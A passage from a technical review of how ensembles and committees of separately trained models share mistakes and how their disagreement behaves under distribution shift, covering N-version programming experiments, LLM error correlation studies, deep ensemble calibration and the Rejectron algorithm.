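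The measurements are informative, but the theorem supports the conclusion less than it seems to. It assumes that the model is correctly specified, that the data determine its weights, and that each training run finds the weights that fit best. Under these conditions the seed would not affect the result, so the seed part would be zero and a deep ensemble would report no uncertainty, much as in Young's first theorem. The large seed part in the experiments shows that real networks violate the assumptions, so the theorem does not guarantee that the bootstrap total is correct for them. Jain and Bates acknowledge that correct specification and identifiable weights are doubtful for deep networks.

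Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, also attribute most of the disagreement between ensemble members with different random starts to the randomness of training, but they regard this as a weakness. They train each member under a different assumption about how much future data will differ from the training data, so the members' disagreement also reflects uncertainty about that difference.

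## Measurements of shared mistakes among separately trained models

Committee members trained from different seeds or on different data can still make the same mistakes, and these trigger no query because the members don't disagree. Software engineers met this problem decades ago in N-version programming, in which several teams independently write the same program, the versions run side by side, and a vote decides the output. Its advocates expected large gains in reliability because they assumed the versions would fail independently.

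### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, which described how an anti-missile system should decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

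Six programs never failed, and the average program failed 702 times. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if failures had been independent at the observed failure rates. Eight programs failed together on two of the 1,255 inputs.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the task required. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is zero or 180 degrees, and other programmers tested for only one of these. These were errors of understanding. All the shared faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working separately make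 mistakes in the same places.

Their published counts also show how a committee that queries would have done. The table gives averages over all possible groups of three programs.

| Rule for three programs | Failures per million inputs | If failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority | 37 | 1.1 |
| Query unless all three agree | at most 1.1 | 0.0002 |

Voting among three programs prevents about 95% of a single program's failures, but it still fails over 30 times as often as it would if the programs failed independently. Querying whenever the three disagree catches every error except on inputs where all three fail, and requires about 2,070 queries per million inputs. A committee of all 27 programs would have queried 16,461 times and let no error through, because on every input at least 19 programs were right.

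### Objections and a repeat with coding agents

Advocates of N-version programming, mainly Algirdas Avizienis and his former students, objected that the programs were of low quality and that a stricter development process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' published experiments. They also found no evidence that the critics' later experiment had tested independence. It had counted identical faults, but different faults can also make two programs fail on the same input. A NASA-led study of 20 programs, which one of the critics helped to run, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

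Knight and Leveson had concluded only that calculations based on independence can overstate reliability. They had never claimed that redundancy is useless, and neither experiment showed that it is. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, added that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for systems that must almost never fail. The same difficulty applies to a committee meant to prevent rare catastrophes, since a test of ordinary size may not include any.

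*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the original experiment forty years later with AI systems that write and test code on their own. It used the same specification, with 23 language models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of these programs never failed in a million further tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

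The other 21 programs form 210 pairs, and in 121 of these pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. In 81 of those 121 pairs, the two programs used different programming languages, and in 87 they came from different agent systems. The most common cause was a geometry error. Many programs checked whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size by calculating the circle that passes through all three, but a smaller circle can contain the points when they form a triangle with an angle over 90 degrees. Majority voting in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have reduced it to about 0.3.

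### Agreement between wrong answers

Models that answer questions are wrong far more often than these programs, so two of them will often be wrong together by chance. Geirhos and colleagues corrected for this in a 2020 comparison of image classifiers, using a measure called error consistency. It compares the rate at which two classifiers are both right or both wrong to the rate their accuracies would produce if their errors were unrelated. For two classifiers that are each 90% accurate, that expected rate is 82%.

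Error consistency does not record which wrong answer each model gives, although two different wrong answers still trigger a query in a committee. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore developed a measure that counts different wrong answers as disagreement, adjusts for accuracy, and uses the probability each model assigns to every option. With this measure, they found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

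Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* using a simpler measure, which is how often two models choose the same wrong option when both miss a question. Their data came from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, and newer models have since surpassed the ones they studied.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong answers |
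|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

A regression predicts this agreement from the models' characteristics. On Helm, it gives 60% for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate. On HuggingFace, the same change in accuracy adds only five percentage points. Some pairs agreed for no known reason. For example, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

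Shared mistakes also affect the results when one model is used to check another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, weaker models got credit for mistakes they shared with that model, so their accuracy looked higher than it was.

### How many independent forecasters three models are worth

Correlated errors limit the benefit of averaging as well as of voting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now superseded, by asking them for probabilities on 568 already resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, and 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training.

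Suppose n forecasters have errors with the same variance σ², and the errors of every pair have correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is then σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. For m independent forecasters it is σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent forecasters that the group is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With n = 3 and ρ = 0.77, m is 3/2.54, or about 1.2. Adding more forecasters of the same kind would hardly help, because m can never exceed 1/ρ, which is about 1.3. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, which would make three people worth between 1.9 and 2.5 independent ones.

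The formula covers only the variation around the average error. All three models overestimated the chance of yes by 0.07 to 0.14, so averaging their forecasts leaves a bias of about 0.11.

The correlation of 0.77 also overstates how similarly the models reason, because both models' errors are calculated from the same outcome. If two forecasters each answer every question with their own random number between 0 and 1, and half of the questions resolve to yes, their errors have a correlation of 0.75. Two forecasters who correctly give every fair coin toss a probability near one half have errors with a correlation near 1, though neither has made a mistake. The figure of 1.2 is still a correct measure of how little averaging reduces the total error, but some of that error is randomness no forecaster could have predicted. The comparison with people is fair only if the human studies defined errors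 in the same way.

### Hard inputs, ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys

A high rate of joint failure can have several causes, with different consequences for a committee. Suppose 5% of inputs are hard and each model independently fails on a fifth of them. Two models then fail together on 0.2% of all inputs, 20 times as often as their 1% error rates would suggest. A false belief that all models share and that affects 0.2% of inputs would produce the same rate of joint failure. But ten models would all fail on only five inputs in a billion if the cause were hard inputs, and still on 0.2% if it were the shared belief. Pairwise figures like those of Kim and colleagues can't distinguish these causes. Doing so requires counting how many models fail on each input.

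An ambiguous question can also make reasonable answers look like shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson did not think any of their shared faults came from the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped them correct. But Ron and colleagues found it ambiguous about which of two equivalent angles a program should compare with a threshold. The choice sometimes changes the result when precision is limited. This ambiguity explains some of the failures, but far fewer than the circle error does. When committee members interpret an ambiguous request differently, their disagreement triggers a useful query, but if they all choose the interpretation the user did not intend, the committee goes ahead without asking.

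Wrong answer keys are a more serious problem for the leaderboard results, because they can make agreement on errors appear to rise with accuracy. Suppose the key is wrong for 3% of four-option questions, and two models make independent errors spread evenly over the wrong options. If each model is actually right 70% of the time, they give the same answer on 40% of the questions where both are marked wrong. If each is right 90% of the time, they give the same answer on 73%. This happens because real mistakes become rarer as the models improve, so a larger share of their apparent errors are correct answers marked wrong. The regression of Kim and colleagues compares pairs of models, so it can't separate this effect from a real increase in shared mistakes.

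This objection applies less to the programming experiments, because the researchers examined the code and identified the mistakes. A reference program can also hide shared errors, since the test records no failure if every version and the reference contain the same fault.

### Sources of variety

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, compared several ways of making programs differ, using 12 models, five programming languages and three kinds of prompt on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. The share was 42% when all five programs came from the same kind of prompt, 37% when they were in the same language, and 24% when they came from the same model. Programs from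 the same model were samples from a single trained network, so the result doesn't show how much variety retraining from new seeds would add.

Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, than on ordinary tests. This is a bad sign for committees, whose variety matters most on unusual inputs. But the baseline assumes that all tests within each group are equally hard, so some of the overlap may reflect differences in difficulty.

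Choosing models from different developers or with different architectures adds only limited variety. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by about seven percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by about eight. Even models that differed in both agreed on wrong answers far more often than they would have by picking wrong answers at random. Spiro suggests overlapping training data, similar architectures and similar fine-tuning on human feedback as possible explanations. None of these studies varied only the training data, so they can't show how much variety separate data would add.

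Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to predict which models would fail together. They had 38 models answer each of 100 open-ended prompts 50 times, then compressed answers from two models as one file. If the joint file is much smaller than the two separately compressed files combined, the texts share patterns. They repeated the comparison on randomly shuffled texts to remove similarities that come only from using the same characters.

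Models whose texts shared fewer patterns were less likely to give the same wrong answers on ten benchmarks. The rank correlation between difference in patterns and shared errors was −0.22 after adjusting for accuracy and similarity of meaning, and it was negative on all ten. The corrected rate of joint failure was 0.167 in the most similar group of model pairs and 0.086 in the least similar. Differences in meaning alone barely predicted shared errors. The effect of differences in patterns is modest, and Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing models with fewer shared patterns makes a better committee, leaving that to later work.

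To account for wrong options that many models choose, the correction measures how often the other 36 models choose the same wrong answer. This is sensible for finding unusually similar pairs. But if all 38 models choose the same wrong option, the correction counts the match as expected, although this is the worst case for a committee.

### Voting and querying on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option legal questions. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure may be the share of those models that chose the most popular wrong option. If so, it is automatically 100% when only one model misses a question, and comparing it with the one-third chance that two random wrong answers match would exaggerate the overlap.

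A vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model, and Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help. The vote did beat 11 of the 15 models. The average accuracy of the 15 was 75%, and if their errors had been independent, a vote of models with that accuracy would have been right about 98% of the time. Choosing the best model in advance requires labelled questions, which the bounds relative to the best member also require.

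Models of similar accuracy tended to agree with one another, whichever company made them. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, agreed more with Gemini 3.1 Pro than with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This comparison counts correct answers as well as wrong ones, so two models with 90% accuracy must agree on at least 80% of questions. Overall agreement is therefore weaker evidence of shared mistakes than agreement on wrong answers.

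At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, about the same as the 98.7% expected from 15 models guessing at random. A large committee can include a correct answer by luck when there are only four options, but it can't rely on luck to write a contract or choose among thousands of possible actions.

A committee that queried unless all 15 models agreed would have made at most five errors, since at least one model answered each of the other 300 questions correctly. But it would have queried at least 205 of the 305 questions, because some models got those right and others got them wrong. A smaller committee would query less often and miss more shared errors.

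On five questions, no model was right. For two, the correct option was "both" or "none", and one required a document that the models had not received. The other two were ambiguous or concerned a disputed doctrine, so the models may not have been clearly mistaken. If three models each independently choose the most popular wrong option on such a question with probability 0.87, all three choose it about two thirds of the time, and the committee gives the wrong answer without making a query.

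## Experiments on ensemble disagreement under distribution shift

Separately trained models share many mistakes even on ordinary test questions. A committee matters most on inputs unlike its training data, where each member is more likely to be wrong. If the members also disagree more on those inputs, the committee will query more often as its accuracy falls. This hope combines three increasingly strong claims: disagreement rises on average under a distribution shift, it is higher on the inputs the committee is more likely to get wrong, and it is high on every input where a mistake would cause harm. Only the third claim would replace the asking imitator's guarantee.

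### Shifted data and how to score it

The simplest way to create a shift is to corrupt the test inputs, for example by adding blur, noise or fog to photographs. The right answers stay the same, and the experimenter can vary the severity. Other experiments use data from a different place or time, such as a second photo collection with the same classes or a future climate. The most severe tests use classes that were absent from training, such as house numbers shown to a network trained only on animals and vehicles. Every label the network can give is then wrong, so coverage fails, and only disagreement or low confidence can reveal the problem.

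Calibration measures how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is 90% confident on 100 images and gets 70 right, the gap is 0.2, and the expected calibration error averages such gaps over all levels of confidence. A perfectly calibrated model can still be useless for choosing queries, for instance if it gives every input the same probabilities, equal to the overall class frequencies.

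Detection tests measure how well an uncertainty score separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. The usual summary, AUROC, is the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A third group of tests checks whether the score predicts error, either by computing the rank correlation between the two or by removing the most uncertain inputs and measuring how far the error on the rest falls.

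### The early comparisons

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, gave deep ensembles their standard recipe of about five networks and a loss that rewards accurate probabilities. They trained each network on the full dataset, because a resampled dataset contains only about 63% of the distinct examples and this made the results worse. They reported that the ensembles were more uncertain on unknown classes than on familiar ones. They also argued that an ensemble might do better than an exact Bayesian mixture when realizability fails, because the mixture's weights gradually settle on the single best hypothesis in the set, while an ensemble keeps combining several.

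Three years later, in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared ensembles of ten networks with six other methods on images, text and online advertising data. They corrupted the images in 16 ways, each at five levels of severity, and replaced a growing share of the categories describing each advertisement with random values. The table gives the median and upper quartile of the calibration error across all shifted versions of each dataset. Temperature scaling adjusts a single network's confidence to match its accuracy on familiar data.

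| Method | CIFAR10 | ImageNet | Ad clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127, 0.288 | 0.102, 0.164 | 0.097, 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049, 0.180 | 0.072, 0.129 | 0.113, 0.149 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034, 0.174 | 0.043, 0.109 | 0.085, 0.116 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037, 0.110 | 0.032, 0.053 | 0.100, 0.141 |

Every method's uncertainty estimates got worse as the shift grew, and good calibration on unshifted data did not usually carry over to shifted data. On images, the ensemble's advantage was largest under the shifts that harmed calibration most. On ad clicks, the ensemble was slightly worse calibrated than a single network, although its probabilities were better overall at most levels of shift. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit of an ensemble of fifty.

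Most of these measurements use the confidence of the average prediction, which falls both when the members disagree and when their individual predictions are uncertain. They show that ensembles were the best of the methods available in 2019, but not how much of the benefit came from disagreement.

### Why careful Bayesian averaging can do worse

On corrupted CIFAR10 images, the long-run Hamiltonian Monte Carlo sampler was less accurate than a deep ensemble, despite being much closer to the exact posterior. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) found in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* that the sampler could also do worse than a single ordinary network. On the most heavily pixelated images, its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the single network, although it was more than five percentage points better on clean images.

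Their explanation starts with handwritten digits, where the corner pixels are black in every training image. Black pixels have the value zero, so their weights don't affect how well the network fits the data, and the posterior for these weights is the same as the prior. Each network drawn from the posterior therefore has random weights on these pixels. If noise makes the pixels nonzero at test time, the random weights disturb the later layers. With 100 such pixels, weights with a standard deviation of 0.1 and noise that raises every pixel to 0.5, the input to one neuron shifts by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging over many networks doesn't cancel the disturbance, because the networks are not linear. Ordinary training penalizes large weights, which pushes the unused ones to zero, so the corner pixels don't affect the trained network's output.

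The same thing happens with any fixed linear relation among the inputs. If two neighbouring pixels are always equal in training, the data determine the sum of their weights but not the difference, which matters once the pixels differ. In one set of tests on digits with added fog or changed brightness, a Bayesian neural network was no better than guessing, while an ensemble of ten stayed above 90% accuracy.

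Izmailov and colleagues point out that the Bayesian model did contain a good solution, since ordinary training found one. The posterior did not concentrate on it because nothing in the training data favored it. Low accuracy may still be acceptable in a committee that can query, because networks with different random weights on the corner pixels should disagree when those pixels light up, and the committee could then request a label. The members of a deep ensemble all learn to ignore the corners. That is right if the corners contain noise, but if they contain a warning, every member would miss it and none would disagree. Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior that keeps weights such as those on the corner pixels close to zero. This improves accuracy on corrupted inputs but would also remove the disagreement those weights produce.

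### Ensembles and larger single networks

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, separated disagreement from the members' own uncertainty. They measured the uncertainty of a prediction as one minus the sum of its squared probabilities. With this measure,

uncertainty of the average = disagreement + average uncertainty of the members,

where disagreement is the variance of the members' probabilities, added up over the classes. If one network gives two classes 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.5 each, the members' uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.34. The average prediction, 0.7 and 0.3, has an uncertainty of 0.42, so disagreement contributes 0.08.

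If disagreement were a separate sign of unfamiliarity, it would be higher on shifted images than on familiar ones even when the individual members were equally unsure. Abe and colleagues found almost no such difference in ten kinds of ensemble trained on CIFAR10 and three trained on ImageNet. Disagreement rose on shifted data, but only about as much as the members' own uncertainty would predict. A larger single network also matched the gains from averaging. On CIFAR10, an ensemble of four networks and one wider network had nearly identical scores and improved on a small network for largely the same images. A network's performance on familiar data predicts its performance on shifted data quite closely, and ensembles followed the same relation as single networks.

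This result and that of Ovadia and colleagues appear to conflict, but they can both be true because the comparisons were different. Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in each layer of a single network and saw no improvement under moderate or strong shift. Doubling the filters gave the network about four times as many weights, while the ensemble had ten times as many. Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble with a network chosen to perform equally well.

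Their comparison with a larger network evaluates the quality of the average prediction. A larger network still outputs one set of probabilities, which cannot distinguish a fair coin from a trick coin whose bias is unknown. Similar levels of disagreement on two datasets also don't show whether images with more disagreement are misclassified more often than others on which the members are equally unsure.

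The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the right answer. Disagreement, measured as the variance of predictions across members, equals the average member's Brier score minus the ensemble's. It therefore measures how much averaging reduces the error, not how much error remains. If every member gives the same wrong class a probability of 0.99 and the right class 0.01, disagreement is zero but the Brier score is 1.96 out of a possible 2.

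### The average rise in disagreement

In one climate study, disagreement did respond separately. McAfee and Barnes (2025), in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, trained ensembles of 100 networks to forecast El Niño, the recurring warming of the tropical Pacific, up to 24 months ahead. All the data came from a climate model that simulates the years 1850 to 2100, so the right answers for the future were known. Ensembles trained only on earlier decades made larger errors as the simulated climate warmed, and their disagreement began to rise around 2040. Errors and disagreement rose less in an ensemble that had also trained on the warmer decades.

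For forecasts more than about ten months ahead, the individual networks became slightly more confident as their forecasts got worse, while disagreement between them increased. A single network's uncertainty would therefore have given no warning. Abe and colleagues looked for this pattern in image classifiers and did not find it. The difference may come from the amount of randomness in the task. Two years ahead, the ensembles were right only about 35% of the time in familiar conditions, with 25% expected by chance, so each network was already very uncertain and could not become much more so.

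The rise also depends on how much the members differ. BatchEnsemble is a smaller design in which all members share one weight matrix per layer, and each member rescales the matrix's rows and columns by its own factors. For a layer with a million weights, four members need about 1,008,000 numbers, compared with four million if each had its own matrix. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, trained both kinds of ensemble on CIFAR10 and tested them on clean images, on the most severe corruptions, and on photographs of house numbers. The table reports disagreement, calculated with the same entropy formula that Young used.

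| Method | Disagreement: clean | Corrupted | House numbers | Calibration error: clean | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.176 | 0.277 | 0.007 | 0.206 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.022 | 0.088 | 0.122 | 0.021 | 0.251 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.032 | 0.308 |
| Single network | – | – | – | 0.034 | 0.323 |

BatchEnsemble's members hardly disagreed, even on images of house numbers. In a further test, on handwritten digits, their weights were almost identical. The original BatchEnsemble paper had reported better results, but with larger networks and longer training than Zamyatin and colleagues used.

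Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, reached the opposite conclusion for tabular data and time series, where BatchEnsemble matched deep ensembles. They suggest that image networks already share so many weights that the members can't become different, but acknowledge that this doesn't explain the result on digits, which came from a plain network without that kind of sharing. To create a shift, they moved examples with extreme values of two important variables from the training data to the test set. On California house prices, the deep ensemble's disagreement (variance) rose from 0.001 to 0.386. On a diabetes dataset, both disagreement and error barely changed, so a larger rise in disagreement would only have caused unnecessary queries.

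The evidence suggests that disagreement in deep ensembles rises on average when a shift is large enough to reduce accuracy, but the rise is often too small. In the tests of Zamyatin and colleagues, the deep ensemble's error rate rose almost ninefold, from 4.8% to 42.5%, while disagreement rose less than fivefold and calibration became poor. On house prices, the deep ensemble's predicted variance was instead too high. It implied typical errors of about 0.65, on data scaled to lie between 0 and 1, when the actual figure was 0.18. A threshold for querying that works well on familiar data can therefore be too high or too low after a shift.

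### Estimating accuracy without labels

Disagreement between training runs can also be used to estimate accuracy on new, unlabelled data. As in query by committee, two members can disagree exactly as often as a single member errs, but this requires only calibrated vote shares, not exact posterior draws. If 80% of a large committee labels an image a cat and 20% a dog, two random members disagree with probability 0.32. A random member errs equally often if 80% of the images with this split are cats and 20% are dogs. The vote shares only have to match the labels in this way on average over many inputs.

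A distribution shift can break an ensemble's calibration without changing its votes. For example, consider a group of images that 80% of the members label "cat" and 20% label "not cat". If only half of these images are cats after the shift, a randomly chosen member is wrong 50% of the time, but two randomly chosen members still disagree only 32% of the time. Checking calibration after the shift requires labels from the shifted data, and those labels could be used to measure accuracy directly.

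The calibration results suggest how large the error could be. They concern averaged probabilities instead of votes, but the two are close when each network is nearly certain of its own label. For half of the corrupted CIFAR10 datasets that Ovadia and colleagues used, the ensemble's calibration error was at most 0.037, so an estimate of accuracy based on its average confidence would have been off by less than four percentage points. On the severe corruptions that Zamyatin and colleagues used, accuracy was 57.5% and the calibration error was 0.206. If the ensemble was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 78%, and the same kind of estimate would have been about twenty points too high.

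Disagreement between two networks gives a lower limit on their average error rate without any calibration. When they give different labels, at least one is wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their rate of disagreement. If they disagree on 30% of new inputs, their average error rate is at least 15%. High disagreement is therefore good evidence of a problem. Disagreement gives no upper limit on error, however, because the networks may also be wrong where they agree, so low disagreement is weak evidence that there is no problem.

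### Ranking inputs by risk

When a committee can make only a limited number of queries, its disagreement must rank inputs correctly, even if the scale is wrong. Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* for networks that replace slow engineering simulations. They trained five networks to predict air pressure and friction on the surface of fastback cars, whose roofs slope down to the tail, and tested them on two other body styles. An engineer would use the uncertainty to decide which cars still need a full simulation.

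The typical error on familiar cars was three times what the ensemble's disagreement implied. After a correction based on 100 more fastbacks, the 95% intervals contained the true values 95% of the time, to within half a percentage point, on all three body styles. Across the surface points of each car, disagreement and error had a moderate rank correlation of about 0.55. When Tangsali and colleagues ranked whole cars and sent the most uncertain to the simulator, the error on the rest fell only modestly. For drag, the number engineers mainly care about, uncertainty was not consistently related to error. If all five networks overestimate every car's drag by the same amount, ranking by disagreement cannot detect the error.

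Five members also give an imprecise estimate of disagreement. Even if their predictions were independent draws from a Gaussian distribution, the standard deviation calculated from them would have a relative error of about 35%. Reducing that to 10% would take about 51 networks, more than most projects could train.

Blørstad and colleagues found that errors generally grew as they included predictions with higher uncertainty, and that trends were similar under shift. On one set of daily temperatures, a single network ranked its forecasts in the wrong order, while both kinds of ensemble ranked them correctly. But less disagreement doesn't necessarily make one method more accurate than another. On the shifted house prices, dropout's error was three times that of the deep ensemble, even though its predictions disagreed less than half as much.

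In the El Niño forecasts, disagreement rose by similar amounts whatever phase the ocean was in, but accuracy fell most when forecasts started from the cold phase, La Niña. Errors also grew most, in relative terms, at some forecast lengths where disagreement grew less. McAfee and Barnes conclude that disagreement can signal a harmful shift but "is not designed for predicting the resultant model errors". Together, these studies suggest that disagreement within one committee gives a useful but imperfect ranking of cases, best suited to deciding which to check first.

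### Missed inputs

None of the experiments supports the claim that disagreement flags every harmful input, and several contradict it. Tangsali and colleagues found that disagreement hardly distinguished notchback cars, which have a separate boot, from the familiar fastbacks, with an AUROC of 0.562. This failure did little harm because the pressure error was only 4% higher on notchbacks. Disagreement distinguished estate cars, which have blunt rear ends, from fastbacks better, with an AUROC of 0.883. However, it was only 11% higher on estate cars while the pressure error was 35% higher, and a random estate car still had lower disagreement than a random fastback about one time in eight.

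Results were similar when the CIFAR10 ensembles had to detect house numbers. At a true-positive rate of 95%, Zamyatin and colleagues measured a false-positive rate of 20% for the deep ensemble and 32% for a single network. Suppose a committee catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flags 20% of familiar ones, and one input in a thousand is unfamiliar. Over a million inputs, it would make 950 useful queries and nearly 200,000 unnecessary ones, and miss 50 unfamiliar inputs.

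The clearest evidence of shared confident errors comes from a test on bacterial DNA. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on ten classes of bacteria, then tested them on data that included sequences from 60 unseen classes. The deep ensemble did better than every other method, but it was right less than 65% of the time on sequences where it was at least 90% confident. Ten networks can average 90% or more only if at least eight give the same class a probability above one half, so most of the committee made the same mistake on more than a third of these sequences.

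Even a perfect result on such a test would not rule out a disastrous miss. If a committee flagged all of 1,000 harmful test inputs, it could still miss up to 0.3% of harmful inputs from the same source, at 95% confidence. The test would put no limit on the miss rate for harmful inputs from other sources.

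## Committees trained to disagree on new data

An ordinary ensemble relies on random starting weights to make its members differ on the inputs that matter. A more direct approach is to train one predictor, then search for a second that fits the same labels but gives different answers on new inputs. If a plausible second predictor exists, the labels don't determine the answers for those inputs, and the committee should query or abstain.

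Kosoy suggested an early form of this under michaelcohen's post. She proposed training a second model towards the opposite of each prediction, then comparing the two models by training time or the size of their weights. A second model that is almost as easy to fit is a serious rival, while one that needs far more training or much larger weights is probably contrived. This would take an extra training run for every prediction, so most methods that researchers have analysed or tested look for rivals to a whole batch of predictions at once.

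### Two features that fit the same labels

Suppose a network learns from pictures of red squares, all labelled yes, and blue circles, all labelled no. At least four simple rules fit these labels perfectly. They differ only on combinations that the training data lack:

| Answer yes if the object is | Red circle | Blue square |
|---|---|---|
| red | yes | no |
| square | no | yes |
| both red and square | no | no |
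| red or square | yes | yes |

Neural networks tend to pick up the simplest feature that predicts the labels, which here is probably colour. Ten networks trained from ten random starts may all follow colour, so they agree on red circles and never query one. Searching for the rule that disagrees with colour on the most new pictures finds shape, because shape is the only one of the four rules that differs from colour on both combinations.

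When there are only two possible answers and two members disagree, one of them must be right. The committee therefore has coverage on red circles and blue squares whichever rule is true. However, one label may not be enough to choose between the members. If the true rule is "both red and square", the label for a red circle is no, which rules out the colour rule. A learner that then relies on the shape rule will be wrong about every blue square. If it first searches for a rival to the shape rule, it finds the "both" rule, which also fits all the labels so far, and queries a blue square as well.

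### A guarantee for arbitrary test inputs

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves that searching for rival classifiers can limit both errors and abstentions, even on inputs that an adversary chooses. The learner trains a classifier on n labelled examples from one distribution. The adversary inspects the classifier, then replaces any number of n ordinary test inputs. The learner sees the whole test batch, without labels, and decides which inputs to reject. It needs the whole batch because an adversary who finds one mistake can repeat it indefinitely, and no single copy looks suspicious on its own.

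The Rejectron algorithm first finds a classifier h that fits every training label. It then looks for a second classifier in the same class that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with it on as many of the remaining test inputs as possible. If the two disagree on more than a fraction ε of the test batch, the algorithm rejects every input on which they differ and searches again. Otherwise it stops and uses h to classify the test inputs it has not rejected.

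The limit on errors follows from realizability. If the accepted inputs that h got wrong made up more than a fraction ε of the batch, the true rule would be a rival that fits the training data and contradicts h on those inputs. The search would have found the true rule, or a rival at least as good, and would have continued. The limit on rejections holds because the algorithm never rejects a training example and needs at most 1/ε rounds. Ordinary test inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples, so a simple enough set of rules that accepts every training example is unlikely to reject many ordinary test inputs.

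For a class of VC dimension d, both rates are, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

ε* = √((2d/n) log₂ 2n) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ).

With d = 10 and 95% confidence, this is 5.9% for 100,000 training examples and as many test inputs, and 2.0% for a million of each. The rejection rate is for the ordinary inputs before the adversary changed any. The algorithm may reject any number of the altered inputs, and it should reject all of them if they are all strange. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that no learner can do much better in general, since the combined rate must be at least on the order of √(d/n).

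Unlike a faulty sampler, an exact search can't overlook part of the version space. In the earlier high-low game with a special symbol, Rejectron would have to find a hypothesis of the kind the sampler never returned if ε is below 5%, because no label rules out such a hypothesis and the symbol makes up 5% of the inputs.

But the guarantee still limits only the average error. With a million test inputs and ε at 2%, the algorithm may give 20,000 wrong answers, and an adversary who needs only one disastrous error can hide it among them. Lowering ε to 0.1% raises the limit on rejections to 42% of ordinary inputs. With ε below one in a million, the formula allows the algorithm to reject everything. The algorithm then makes no errors on the batch, because it rejects every input on which any rival differs from h, much like the unanimity rule of Li and colleagues.

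### The exact optimizer

Each round of Rejectron requires a procedure that finds the classifier with the fewest errors on a set of labelled examples. The algorithm gives this procedure an artificial dataset in which each test input appears once, with the opposite of h's label, and each training example appears n + 1 times, so that agreement on the training data always takes priority. With n = 100,000, the dataset has about ten billion examples. Usually no classifier in the class fits all the reversed labels, so the procedure must find the best imperfect fit, which is computationally intractable in general, even for linear separators. If it returns a classifier that is not the best fit, the algorithm may stop too early, and the limit on errors no longer holds.

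Realizability matters just as much. If the best rule in the class can err on a fraction η of both the training and the test distribution, no learner can guarantee that its error rate and rejection rate are both below √(η/8), which is 7.9% for η = 5%.

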